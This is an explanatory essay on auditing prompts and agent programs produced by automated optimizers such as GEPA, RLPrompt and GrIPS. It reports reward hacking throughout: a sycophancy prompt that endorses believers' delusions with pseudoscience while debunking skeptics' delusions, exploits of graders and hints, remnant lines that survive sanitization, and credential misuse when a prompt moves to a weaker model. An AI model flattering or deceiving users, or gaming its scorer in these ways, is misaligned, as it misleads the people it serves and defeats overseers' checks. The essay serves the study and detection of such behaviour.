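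The most revealing prompt that Biddulph and Carroll published comes from Targeted Sycophancy. It opens with the aim of maximizing reward by imitating an "Expert" whose commentary changes completely with the user's history. The first step is to search the user's memories and decide which of two types the user is:

| | "Skeptic" | "Believer" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the user's history | Consults doctors or lawyers, cross-checks facts, follows regulations | Applies advice as given, acts without review, rejects outside opinions |
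| What to conclude about the user's suspicion | It is a delusion, a reaction to stress or a mistake | It is true, and hidden knowledge or advanced technology supports it |
| What to cite | Psychology, neuroscience, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, embedded technology, quantum mechanics, energy |

The rest of the prompt is mostly about style. It prohibits section headings, asks for a lot of bold type and a serious, empathetic tone, and lays out the reply paragraph by paragraph. Two sample replies follow. One tells a skeptical user that there is no evidence that tiles can track people, and the other tells a believer that industrial surveillance is real and advises buying pouches that block signals.

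An auditor who read this prompt would almost certainly notice the strategy. It would be much harder to find by reading conversations, because each one contains only one kind of user. The agent would look gullible where it endorses a delusion and sensible where it debunks one. To discover that it does both on purpose, the auditor would have to compare many conversations and think of sorting them by how much the users trusted AI.

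The prompt also reveals details of the scorer. It contains a recommendation to send skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the scoring rules for those users required the reply to "suggest talking to a human". Biddulph and Carroll suggest using optimized prompts in this way to find flaws in a score before anyone trains a model on it. A Hinted MMLU prompt about following hints would show developers that they need to remove the hints from their data, and a Word Chain prompt about sounding confident would show them that the grader shouldn't see the model's commentary. Developers could do this without deploying the optimized prompt, so they would be no worse off if it failed to mention an exploit.

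Some evidence from outside Biddulph and Carroll's tasks suggests that GEPA's prompts can reveal strategies that nobody supplied. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes teams of agents with a designated channel for querying information. The optimized prompts for some models contained rules for using visible features of the task to predict what an agent needed to know, so the agents could succeed without the channel. Neither the agents nor GEPA's feedback had access to the label that marked a case as unsafe. The paper prints the prompts and calls the learned policies "directly inspectable".

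It also prints all three prompts that separate GEPA runs produced for Qwen3-4B, a small model. Comparing them is useful because a single prompt may depend heavily on chance. A reader of Biddulph and Carroll's work also suggested comparing prompts from several optimizer runs on their tasks. A strategy that appeared in every run would be better evidence of what the score rewards than one that appeared once.

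### Shortening and sanitizing

The sycophancy prompt has a lot of padding around its main rule, which is common. *PREFPO*, which introduces a competing optimizer, found that existing methods produced prompts 14.7 times as long as the originals, or prompts in which 34% of the content was repetitive. Some of the extra lines don't help. In *Masked Erosion* (2026), GEPA edited the instructions of an agent that handled credentials, and accepted 33 of 181 valid proposals. Scores on the validation tasks rose by up to 0.22, but the final prompts solved 35% to 45% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original. GEPA had accepted edits whose effects it couldn't distinguish from noise.

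An optimized prompt can contain lines that don't contribute to the reward, and a reader who assumes that every line is there because it works will look for meaning in them. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method that removes these lines. Their shortened sycophancy prompt keeps the rule for sorting users, the kinds of evidence to cite to each type, and a line about recommendations, but drops the formatting rules and sample replies. This saves the auditor time and provides some evidence about cause, since the score depends on the lines that remain.

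The next step is sanitization, which removes the lines that describe unwanted behavior. Biddulph and Carroll illustrate it on the shortened prompt, although they did not combine shortening and sanitization in their experiments. This leaves the agent with two instructions, to explain that there is no scientific evidence for the user's idea, citing psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy.

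Sanitization generally lowered the proxy reward Ĵ, raised the true reward J, and made hacking less frequent. Removing instructions for exploiting the score would be expected to lower Ĵ. But if the sanitizer had just damaged the prompt, J would probably have fallen too. Since J rose, the optimized prompts must have contained useful advice that the sanitizer kept.

A language model did the sanitizing in these experiments. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could do it instead, because each run leaves only one prompt to inspect. The person would still need to know which behavior is unwanted. In the sycophancy example, the sanitized prompt is roughly the skeptics' half of the original, now applied to everyone. That is the right half to keep if the company wants honest answers, but the prompt doesn't indicate this. The choice would be harder if both strategies sounded reasonable.

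Models that review edits can also misread them. *Masked Erosion* used a language model to judge whether GEPA's rewrites had weakened a check on credentials. The model flagged 17 rewrites, but 13 of them had replaced the check with a stricter rule. These false alarms are safer than missed problems, but a sanitizer that made the same mistake would delete safeguards from the prompt.

### Using a trained model as a teacher

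GEPA makes a few large changes to a text, while RL makes many small changes to the weights, so GEPA can miss strategies that RL finds. To get some of the benefits of both, Biddulph and Carroll first trained a model with RL on the same task, then showed GEPA examples of that model's work. GEPA's rewriting model could use these examples to look for instructions that would make a model without the RL training behave the same way.

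This improved GEPA's results and partly closed the gap with RL. It helped even when Biddulph and Carroll withheld the teacher's chain of thought, so it might also work with a teacher that doesn't reason in writing, or whose reasoning is unreadable. To audit a weight update, a company that had trained its booking agent could have GEPA write a prompt that imitates the agent, then read the prompt to get an idea of what the training had taught.

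The auditor should treat such a prompt as a hypothesis. GEPA works from a sample of the teacher's behavior, and different rules can fit the same sample. A teacher that had learned to flatter users who write excitedly might appear to flatter users who trust AI, if the trusting users in the sample happened to write excitedly. The auditor could tell these rules apart by testing the teacher on calm users who trust AI and excited users who don't. Even if the prompt stated the wrong rule, it would have suggested what to test. The prompt may also capture only part of the teacher's behavior and leave out the part the auditor is looking for.

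### Habits that the prompt doesn't mention

An optimizer adds instructions that improve the score. If the model already cheats without being asked, there is no reason to add an instruction to cheat.

Biddulph and Carroll ran into this problem with an earlier version of Word Chain, which asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. Even before optimization, the model often wrote no criticism, which the flawed score rewarded, so the optimized prompt didn't have to mention it. They changed the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The model then had to learn to suppress its criticism, so GEPA had a new behavior to describe in the prompt.

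That fixed the experiment, but an auditor can't usually fix a working agent in the same way. If the booking agent's underlying model already tended to gloss over errors, GEPA could raise its score by adding instructions about greetings and seat preferences. The optimized prompt would accurately describe everything optimization had added, but the agent would still hide failed bookings. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that measuring what a task encourages may require starting with a model that doesn't already hack. An auditor who can't choose the model can at least run the agent with its original prompt and see how often it misbehaves.

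*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which optimization left the prompt unchanged. The researchers tried GEPA, as an alternative to training, to get a small model, Qwen3-8B, to endorse users' actions about as often as people do. A reply scored 1 if it matched a human reply to the same message in endorsing the action or not, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 mini proposed new instructions based on the results. After about 8,000 scored replies, no proposal had scored higher than the original prompt, so GEPA kept the original, and the model endorsed actions as often as before.

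An auditor who compared the two prompts would correctly conclude that nothing had changed, but would not learn that the model's endorsement rate differed from people's, because that tendency was in the weights from the start.

### Instructions that work by suggestion

A more troubling failure for auditors occurred in a few cases, when the sanitizer removed the main description of a hack but left other lines that still caused some hacking, though less often than the full prompt did. Biddulph and Carroll call these lines remnants.

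One remnant came from a version of Hinted MMLU in which the hint looked like a Python script for grading the answer. A line that introduced the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, the remnant was a list of jargon for the model to use, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance". The list contained no instruction to agree with anyone, but those words are hard to use about a user's suspicions without making the suspicions sound plausible, and the model tended to support them with pseudoscience.

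Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful person to notice odd lines and consider whether they might be hacks. That seems reasonable for the grading script, which has no obvious place in instructions for answering exam questions. The jargon list would be easier to miss because it appeared among rules about tone and formatting. A reader who already knew about the sycophancy would probably remove the list, but one still checking for a problem might not. Rerunning the agent after sanitization and measuring the hacking rate again would help, since that is how Biddulph and Carroll found the remnants.

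A prompt can also pass on a hack through examples. If it includes a sample conversation in which the agent hides a failed booking, the model can copy the behavior even though no instruction recommends it. The auditor then has to guess how far the model will generalize. The model might learn to hide failed bookings, to hide all errors, or to tell customers whatever they want to hear. All three lessons fit the example equally well, and the broadest would affect conversations unrelated to bookings.

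Wahi's rules for examples reduce this uncertainty. An optimizer in those systems could not copy sentences from the test cases and had to replace names and dates with placeholders. Each example also had to describe a situation, state the principle that applied, and show one action that broke the principle and one that followed it. Wahi considers the stated principle the most important requirement, because an example whose writer can't state a principle teaches only a single case. An auditor can also read the principle to see what the example was meant to teach. The model may still learn something else, but the auditor can test whether it does.

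### A case from production

The prompts in Biddulph and Carroll's study came from tasks designed for cheating. The main example here from real use is Wahi's vocabulary trick, in which the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a rigid preamble full of keywords the grader rewarded. This raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent more precise. Nobody had directed the optimizer to this weakness in the grader.

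The documentation for this case is thin. Wahi reports single runs on models from one proprietary family, and the systems can't be released, so nobody else can repeat the work directly. Only the compliance suites had separate grades for explanations, and each has fewer than twenty cases. At that size, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two percentages cover different numbers of cases unless Wahi pooled several suites. The improvement is probably too large to be noise, since repeated tests usually differed by at most one case, but its exact size doesn't mean much. Wahi's later framework paper repeats the figures without adding new evidence.

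The case still suggests that sanitization could miss instructions that look like ordinary style rules. The sycophancy prompt mentions maximizing reward in its opening line, but a sanitizer looking for descriptions of cheating would have had little reason to remove an instruction of this kind.

Wahi gives an even clearer example of how a rule's wording can fail to show whether it is overfitted. In the example, an optimizer adds a rule that limits contracts to a certain number of months. If the number comes from a published standard, the rule is correct and will remain so for new contracts. If the optimizer chose it because three failing test cases happened to exceed it, the rule is overfitted to the test. The text could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to know where the number came from to tell them apart. This is another reason to keep the optimizer's diagnoses.

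Optimizers seem to game their evaluation criteria fairly often. *PREFPO* calls this prompt hacking and reports a rate of 86% for TextGrad, an established optimizer, and 37% for its own method. Both figures come from PREFPO's own developers, but they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the 37%.

Some developers respond by telling the optimizer not to cheat. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a software engineering assistant, includes a version of GEPA written as instructions for an AI agent, with a warning in capital letters against reward hacking. Such a warning may well prevent some exploits, but Biddulph and Carroll's experiments don't cover this situation, because their optimizer was free to describe its hacks openly. If a team rejected every prompt that openly described a hack and kept optimizing against the same flawed score, the surviving prompts would be those with hacks that were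 harder to recognize. Fixing the score would avoid this, because prompts would no longer score higher for containing the exploit, however it was worded.

Corrupted feedback can also steer an optimizer. In one of Wahi's systems, wrong labels led the optimizer to delete correct tax-compliance rules from the prompt. An auditor who read only the final prompt would have had to notice that the rules were missing, but comparing it with the previous version would have shown the deletion.

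### The same prompt on another model

An auditor who reads a prompt correctly may still reach a conclusion that holds for only one model. *Masked Erosion* divided its agent's instructions into four parts, one of them the rules for using credentials, and let GEPA rewrite all four, optimizing only for task success. The three final prompts kept the credential rules word for word, and none of them led to credential misuse with DeepSeek, the model used during optimization.

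The researchers then ran the prompts on a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The agent misused credentials with two of the three prompts, in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other. It did so in none of the 80 runs with the original prompt. Two cases in 40 could be due to chance, and five are harder to explain that way, although those five came from only three of the twenty tasks.

The paper traces the misuse to an instruction that GEPA had added. When that instruction conflicted with the credential rules, DeepSeek prioritized the rules, but the weaker model sometimes didn't. As with the conflicting instructions about tools in Wahi's agent, reading the prompt wasn't enough to tell which instruction a model would follow. Companies often move an agent to a cheaper model, and they would need to repeat the behavioral tests when they did, even though a text diff would show no change in the prompt.

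## Optimized prompts whose wording does not explain their effect

GEPA's prompts are mostly readable because a language model writes them. Other optimizers build prompts by rearranging phrases or choosing tokens one at a time, and they keep whatever scores best, whether or not it makes sense. A reader may not be able to tell from such a prompt why it works, or even what task it is for.

Most of the evidence comes from studies done in 2022 and 2023 on models that are tiny by current standards. It is therefore better evidence of what a prompt search can produce than of how often today's agents use such prompts.

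### Sensible sentences with unexplained effects

In the mildest cases, the prompts are ordinary sentences. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) reports scores on math questions for many system messages built from interchangeable compliments, requests and encouragements. On one set of ten questions, Mistral-7B, a small open model, got two right with the message "You are highly intelligent. Solve the following math problem. This will be fun!" and three right with "You are as smart as ChatGPT. Answer the following math question."

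Nothing in the wording explains the difference, which may be due to chance. Suppose two messages each gave the model a one-in-four chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others. Their scores on ten questions would still differ about 79% of the time. An optimizer makes this problem worse because it tries many messages and keeps the highest-scoring one. If it tried fifty messages with the same one-in-four chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got six or more questions right. An auditor who looked for the cause of that score in the message's wording would not find it, because the score would be due to luck.

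Other differences are too large for that. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared three handwritten prompts that asked GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. The joint score below is high only if a rewrite keeps the content, has the requested sentiment and reads naturally.

| Main wording, for rewrites in the positive direction | Joint score |
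|---|---|
| "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive" | 62.3 |
| "Change the following sentence from negative sentiment to positive sentiment but keep its semantics" | 50.5 |
| "Rewrite the sentence to be happier but have the same meaning" | 47.4 |

Each score has a spread of at most 0.3 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL only to continue text, not to follow commands. The words "Here is a rewrite" usually come before a rewrite, while a command could come before almost anything. A reader who knew this might guess which prompt would score highest, but only from knowledge of the model, since all three prompts are meant to produce the same thing.

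Even the choice of answer words can affect accuracy. Deng and colleagues used a handwritten prompt to classify sentences from movie reviews with RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in blanks. The model was right 82.8% of the time when the possible answers were "great" and "terrible", but only 76.8% when they were "positive" and "negative".

*GRIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which a prompt worked better without any description of the task. On eight classification tasks, GPT-2 XL averaged 48.4% with the real instructions and 51.9% with a generic instruction to read the task carefully and a list of the possible answers. Two InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did 3 to 3.5 points better with the real instructions. The meaning of an instruction therefore seems to matter more in models trained to follow instructions, which should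 help auditors of current agents.

### Instructions with broken grammar

GrIPS, the optimizer that Prasad and colleagues introduced, can damage an instruction while improving its score. It splits a human-written instruction into phrases, then edits it at random by deleting a phrase, swapping two, paraphrasing one, or restoring one it deleted earlier. In each round it tries five edited versions on 100 examples and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The score combines accuracy with a bonus for varied answers, so GrIPS penalizes an edit that ruins the grammar only if the edit also lowers the score.

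One of the original instructions was to classify tweets as positive or negative. After the search, the full instruction for Curie, the larger InstructGPT model, was "in this task, you are given a text from tweets . In this task." This version improved accuracy. Another instruction described how to tell whether a question was free of errors. The version for GPT-2 XL had a sentence that began "should be indicated as 'no' is grammatically correct if". Prasad and colleagues call this instruction incoherent and actively misleading, but it also improved accuracy.

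The scoring method helps explain how the tweet instruction could lose its categories. Prasad and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "positive" and "negative" and took the higher one, rather than having the model write an answer. The model could not give an invalid answer, so the prompt did not have to name the valid ones. An agent that writes replies and calls tools is not restricted in this way, and it would probably fail if an optimizer deleted its list of permitted actions.

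Some edits left the grammar intact but removed information that an auditor would want. Curie got better at choosing the less toxic of two texts after GrIPS deleted the definition of toxicity from the instruction. Someone reading the new instruction would know the model's task but not what standard it was applying.

The final instructions were shorter than the originals in 68.5% of cases, even though the score did not reward brevity. Deletion was also the most useful kind of edit. Disallowing it lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy by 2.56 points, while disallowing any other single kind lowered it by 1.01 to 1.26 points.

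GrIPS raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy by 9.4 points to 58.9%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.8%. Babbage, the smaller InstructGPT model, reached 60.1%, and only Curie, at 66.1%, clearly beat that baseline. Some of the stranger edits may have done little more than change how often a weak model gave each answer.

Prasad and two colleagues also spent nearly five hours rewriting the instructions by hand, following published guidelines. Their rewrites lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy by 0.7 points and raised the InstructGPT models' accuracy by less than one point each. GrIPS raised accuracy by 2.1 to 5.3 points on the same tests. Experienced people's judgment of which instructions were clearer was a poor predictor of what would help these models, and an auditor relies on much the same judgment to predict the effect of an edit. Prasad and colleagues expect prompt optimization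 to matter less as models get better at understanding instructions.

### How a search chooses tokens

Gradient-guided discrete search doesn't start from an instruction. Suppose a developer wants a ten-token prompt for classifying reviews as positive or negative. The model's input is a review, the ten tokens and a blank, and the developer compares the probabilities the model assigns to "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The loss L is the average of −ln(probability of the correct word) over a set of labeled reviews, so a better prompt has a lower loss.

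If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 ways to replace one token in the prompt. Testing them all would take far too long, but the gradient provides a shortcut. The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient g shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the embedding at each position. The estimated effect of replacing one token is

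ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, describe the loop in Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used version of this search:

1. Start with arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the prompt.
3. Use the estimates to pick a few promising replacements for each token.
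4. Run the model with these replacements and measure the actual loss.
5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and repeat.

Here is one step with invented numbers and two-dimensional embeddings, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The current token is "very", its embedding is (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient at its position is (0.4, −0.3).

| Replacement | Embedding | New minus old | Estimated change in loss | Measured change |
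|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| ollywood | (−0.6, 0.7) | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| not | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.1) | +0.23 | not tested |

The search picks "ollywood", a fragment of "Hollywood", because it lowers the loss most, even though "Truly" would have been easier to understand. The calculation doesn't measure whether the tokens form a phrase, so after a few hundred steps the prompt may contain no phrases.

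*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) changed the procedure so that small improvements could add up. Its method trains a soft prompt, a series of vectors that need not match the embeddings of any tokens. At each step, it finds the token nearest to each vector and computes the gradient for those tokens, but uses it to update the vectors. Once a vector has moved far enough, a different token becomes the nearest. The final prompt consists of the tokens nearest to the final vectors.

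A soft prompt can be trained freely and then interpreted by looking up the nearest tokens, but this simpler method doesn't work well, according to a 2022 paper on "prompt waywardness" by Khashabi and colleagues that Wen and colleagues cite. The nearest tokens often made little sense, and replacing the soft prompt with them greatly reduced performance. An auditor would therefore find a soft prompt about as hard to interpret as an adapter, though the file would be smaller.

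### Strings that work without making sense

Deng and colleagues' RLPrompt instead trains a language model to write the prompts. They kept the weights of distilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, fixed, added a small trainable layer, and used RL to adjust that layer until the model produced high-scoring prompts of two or five tokens.

The optimized prompts were often gibberish. One prompt for classifying news stories into four topics was "imentariesariesaryary", which gave RoBERTa-large an accuracy of about 80%. On movie reviews, the five-token prompts averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the handwritten prompt and 80.6% for training all the model's weights on the same 32 labeled reviews.

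Such a search can also exploit a flawed score. Deng and colleagues warn that if the reward is only the probability of the correct answer, the writer may find strings that push the model toward a single answer for every review. They based the reward on a gap instead. For a positive review,

Gap = P("great") − P("terrible"),

and they multiplied the gap by a larger number when it was positive, so that getting an answer right earned much more than getting close. An auditor who saw only the prompts couldn't tell a string that sorted reviews from one that made the model answer "great" every time, because both could look equally meaningless. The auditor would have to run the model on both kinds of review.

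Some of the strings contained words that could plausibly help. Deng and colleagues often found "Absolutely", "Totally" or "downright" in the prompts for movie reviews, probably because these words often come before a strong opinion. With "Absolutely" alone as the prompt, RoBERTa-large reached 91.7% accuracy and GPT-2 Large reached 87.8%. Repeating the word lowered RoBERTa's accuracy slightly, to 89.2%, but cut GPT-2 Large's to 72.3%, which we could not have predicted just from knowing that the word often comes before a strong opinion.

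Many of these strings also worked on models they were not trained on, which suggests that they do not just exploit a quirk of one model. Two-token prompts that Deng and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Medium reached 90.5% accuracy on movie reviews when used with RoBERTa-large, compared with 90.7% for prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself. Prompts worked less well when moved to smaller models. Those trained on GPT-2 Large scored 88.1% on that model but 65.5% on distilGPT-2, where guessing would give about 50%.

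This transfer suggests that the strings depend on patterns that several models have learned, perhaps from similar training text. It also means a team can't rely on changing models to remove a meaningless string's effect. Deng and colleagues propose taking advantage of the transfer by searching for a prompt on a smaller, cheaper model and using it on a larger one.

### What fluency constraints cost

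Developers can ask a search to prefer natural text. Wen and colleagues used the loss

L = (1 − λ)L_task + λL_fluency,

where L_task measures errors on the task and L_fluency is higher for less natural text. The number λ sets the balance between them. They chose λ = 0.003, so one unit of task loss counted as much as 332 units of fluency loss. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting prompts on GPT-2 Large, with a freely trained soft prompt for comparison.

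| | Movie reviews | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, no fluency term | 88.12% | 77.06% | 87.70% |
| Tokens, λ = 0.003 | 88.05% | 76.94% | 87.78% |
| Soft prompt | 93.35% | 92.76% | 94.65% |

The fluency term barely reduced performance but did little for readability. It produced prompts such as "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay." A reader could guess that this one concerned opinions of films, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested produced coherent English here. The term did seem to help prompts transfer between models. On news topics, prompts moved from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL averaged 67.6% with the term and 59.5% without it, though the results without it varied a lot.

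Readable prompts lose more accuracy when compared with soft prompts, which don't use tokens and scored more than 15 points higher on news topics. A company that cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to use a prompt that nobody could read.

Deng and colleagues tried a much stricter constraint on the rewriting task, limiting the writer at each step to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 ranked most likely to come next. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The constraint reduced the prompts' perplexity from 254,000 to 82, but also lowered the joint score from 61.4 to about 47. One of the fluent prompts for making a review more positive was "I love my life (". It is nearly English, and its cheerful tone may explain part of its effect, but it contains no request to rewrite anything.

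Readable prompts don't have to perform worse. The best handwritten prompt was ordinary English and scored 62.3, slightly more than the average for gibberish. But it was longer than five tokens, so the constrained search could not have produced it. Five positions with 20 choices each allow 3.2 million prompts, while 50,000 choices each allow about 3 × 10²³, nearly all of them nonsense. A search that treats every string alike will therefore usually find nonsense even if an equally good sentence exists. Developers who want readable prompts will probably do better with an optimizer that writes in sentences than with one that chooses tokens under a fluency penalty.

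### What happens inside the model

To study how models process such strings, Melamed and colleagues recorded how a model continued an ordinary prompt, then used gradient-guided search to find a string that made the same continuations likely. They did this with 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, and with a small model they had trained on children's stories using whole words as tokens.

For the story model, one prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its counterpart was a list of nineteen words ending in "Jazz Tom least care Or raking pinched waved glanced dancers." Melamed and colleagues removed the list's tokens one at a time to see which mattered, measuring the KL divergence between the model's behavior before and after each removal. Removing the final period produced a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee", the next most influential token, and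 0.7 for "dancers", the third.

A reader who looked for meaning in the whole list would spend most of their time on words that hardly mattered. But this is also partly true of normal prompts. In the original sentence, the period also had the most influence (14.8), followed by "Tom" (7.7). The final token is especially important because the model makes its next prediction from that position. In most of the models, nouns and punctuation had the most influence in both kinds of prompt.

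Some strings still contained words related to their subject. For example, a request to write a web address for a book recommendation site became a string containing "books", "gateway" and "URL". In the two models whose training data Melamed and colleagues could check, the strings also contained more rare tokens than normal prompts did. The researchers suggest that models have had less training on these tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal.

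The models also processed the strings differently from normal prompts. A simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy using only a few of the numbers inside the model. In the instruction-trained models, the two prompts in a pair produced similar internal activity in the early layers, different activity in the middle layers, and similar activity again in the last few layers, and they led to much the same output. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity could use a classifier like this to flag unusual prompts, but it would not explain what the prompts did.

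The strings matched the normal prompts they were paired with only approximately. Melamed and colleagues kept strings with a divergence of up to 10, which over a continuation of 100 tokens would make each token about 10% less likely on average. They were also searching for copies of normal prompts, so every string already had a readable version. A string that an optimizer finds by maximizing a score may not have one.

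### Results on newer models

In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested RLPrompt on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were answering biomedical questions, detecting hate speech, and answering two kinds of financial questions. In preliminary tests, RLPrompt's short strings scored zero or close to it when used as the whole prompt. Hazman and colleagues therefore added them to the end of a normal prompt, but this lowered the score in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. The average relative loss was 42%. On hate speech, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 70.3% to 25.0%.

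They suggest two reasons. Their tasks need detailed instructions, which a few tokens can't contain, and to save computing power they ran fewer search steps than RLPrompt's developers recommend. A longer search might have done better.

Newer models may still respond to meaningless strings despite this failure. Melamed and colleagues also used Llama 3.2 3B, and for its instruction-trained version they obtained 624 strings that were close enough to their originals, out of 1,200 prompts. The model can clearly respond to nonsense, so the outcome depends a lot on the search method and its objective. Neither study tested such strings on a model larger than 9 billion parameters, which leaves open how the much larger models behind many current agents would respond.

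Hazman and colleagues also tested two optimizers that use a language model to rewrite prompts, OPRO and PromptWizard. These often failed on the small models too, but some of the mistakes were visible in the prompts. OPRO's prompt for Gemma on hate speech replaced the required answers, "hateful" and "not hateful", with "Positive" and "Negative", and accuracy fell from 83% to zero. One of PromptWizard's financial prompts included a question about cheese sales. Llama 3.2 3B tried to answer that question whatever the user had asked, and its score fell from 24.9 to 2.9. A reviewer who knew the task could have caught both problems before running either prompt.

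### When a language model's prompts could become unreadable

RLPrompt shows that a prompt written by a language model can be unreadable. Its prompt writer, DistilGPT-2, had learned from ordinary text, but training one small layer on the task score was enough to make it produce gibberish. GEPA doesn't train the model that rewrites its prompts, so it can select gibberish only if that model already writes some.

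A developer could unintentionally train a rewriting model to write gibberish. Training the model with RL on the scores of its prompts is an obvious way to make a better optimizer, and Hazman and colleagues mention PReWrite, which fine-tunes a language model to rewrite prompts. A large model has a much stronger tendency to write English than distilGPT-2, so its prompts might stay readable through a lot of training. The developer could also penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior, which would act as a fluency constraint. RLPrompt's results don't show how much training a large model would need before its prompts stopped making sense, or how strong the penalty would have to be to prevent that.

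Many small edits could have a similar effect without any training. Hazman and colleagues' optimizer combines paraphrasing by a language model with mechanical edits, such as swapping words or removing common ones. Its prompts went through 35 edits on average, more than a third of them to individual words, and its fullest version improved scores by an average of 56%. That gain gives developers of small models a practical reason to accept mechanical edits. As in GrIPS, each edit only has to improve the score, so the grammar can get worse from one edit to the next.

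Caps on prompt length add to this risk. Words that explain an instruction to a person take up space and may not improve the score. An optimizer that had to shorten the booking agent's prompt might delete the reason for a rule and keep the rule, as GrIPS did when it deleted the definition of toxicity. A limit that left room for explanations, or didn't count them, would reduce this risk.

The agent's job also limits how far its prompt can drift from readable English. Gibberish did best on tasks with a few fixed answers, where the experimenters only had to compare the answers' probabilities. A booking agent has to follow a refund policy, call tools in the right format and write to customers, so its prompt has to contain a lot of information that the model wouldn't otherwise have, and complete gibberish is unlikely to work. A normal prompt with a few odd words added is more plausible, as is one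 where an ordinary phrase has an effect nobody would predict.

A reviewer could easily spot the odd words and refuse any text that nobody can explain, but an ordinary phrase with a hidden effect would probably pass review. Paraphrasing the optimized prompt can expose such phrases. An auditor should also paraphrase the original prompt several times for comparison, because the three handwritten prompts for GPT-2 XL differed by 15 points even though they meant nearly the same thing. If paraphrasing changes the behavior much more for the optimized prompt than for the original, some of what the optimizer found probably depends on the exact wording rather than the meaning.

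## Reviewing agent programs written by machines

Some optimizers can rewrite the agent program as well as the prompt. They can add a tool, make the program retry a failed step, or have one model call check the work of another. For an auditor, code has an advantage over prompts because the computer does exactly what the code specifies, at least until the program calls the model. But someone still has to read the code, and an automated search can produce a lot of it.

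### How a search over programs works

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, described one of the first searches that could change anything in an agent's code. A language model, which they call the meta agent, writes the programs:

1. The search starts with an archive of known agent designs and their scores.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent in words, and writes the code. It then reviews its own design twice to make sure that the idea is new.
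3. The search runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the program crashes, the meta agent gets up to five chances to fix it.
4. The new agent enters the archive with its score, and the meta agent starts again with more designs to learn from.

On a set of math questions, the best agent from 30 rounds of search answered 53.4% correctly. The best handmade design reached 39.0%, and a prompt optimizer that couldn't change the code reached 30.6%. GPT-4 wrote the agents in the search and GPT-3.5 answered the questions, so the scores are long out of date, but they show why developers would want to search over code.

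Each agent was a small program, written as a single function on top of a shared framework of less than 100 lines. Hu and colleagues argue that searching over code makes designs easier to interpret because code is "often readable", which helps with debugging and safety. They also inspected the generated code by hand for harmful behavior. They used the archive to trace the best puzzle-solving agent's method of criticizing its own answers to three ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12.

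The agents' names were less helpful. The meta agent called one of its best math agents "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", although the questions were all text and the framework couldn't yet handle images. The researchers renamed another agent because its name was confusing. Names and comments don't change what the code does, so they can be wrong without affecting the score, and an auditor can't rely on them as much as on the code itself.

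Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent rewrite its own program. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the search picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a feature, and added it to a copy of its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software issues, up from 20% for the first agent.

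Zhang and colleagues worry more about readability than Hu and colleagues did. They warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic" that people can't oversee. As safeguards, they ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the code changes, and kept every version so that a reviewer could trace its lineage. But nobody had to approve a change before the new agent entered the archive.

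More recent searches keep even better records. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the search keeps a folder for every program it has tried, with the source code, scores, and a full trace of each run. A coding agent browses these folders before it writes the next program. *MoMHa* (2026), which uses the same loop to improve accuracy, safety and cost together, reports that the coding agent reads about 82 files before each proposal. *MoMHa* also records each program's parent. This is excellent documentation for an auditor, but a person who took five minutes per file would need almost seven hours to read what the coding agent reads before a single proposal.

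### A perfect score from a deleted marker

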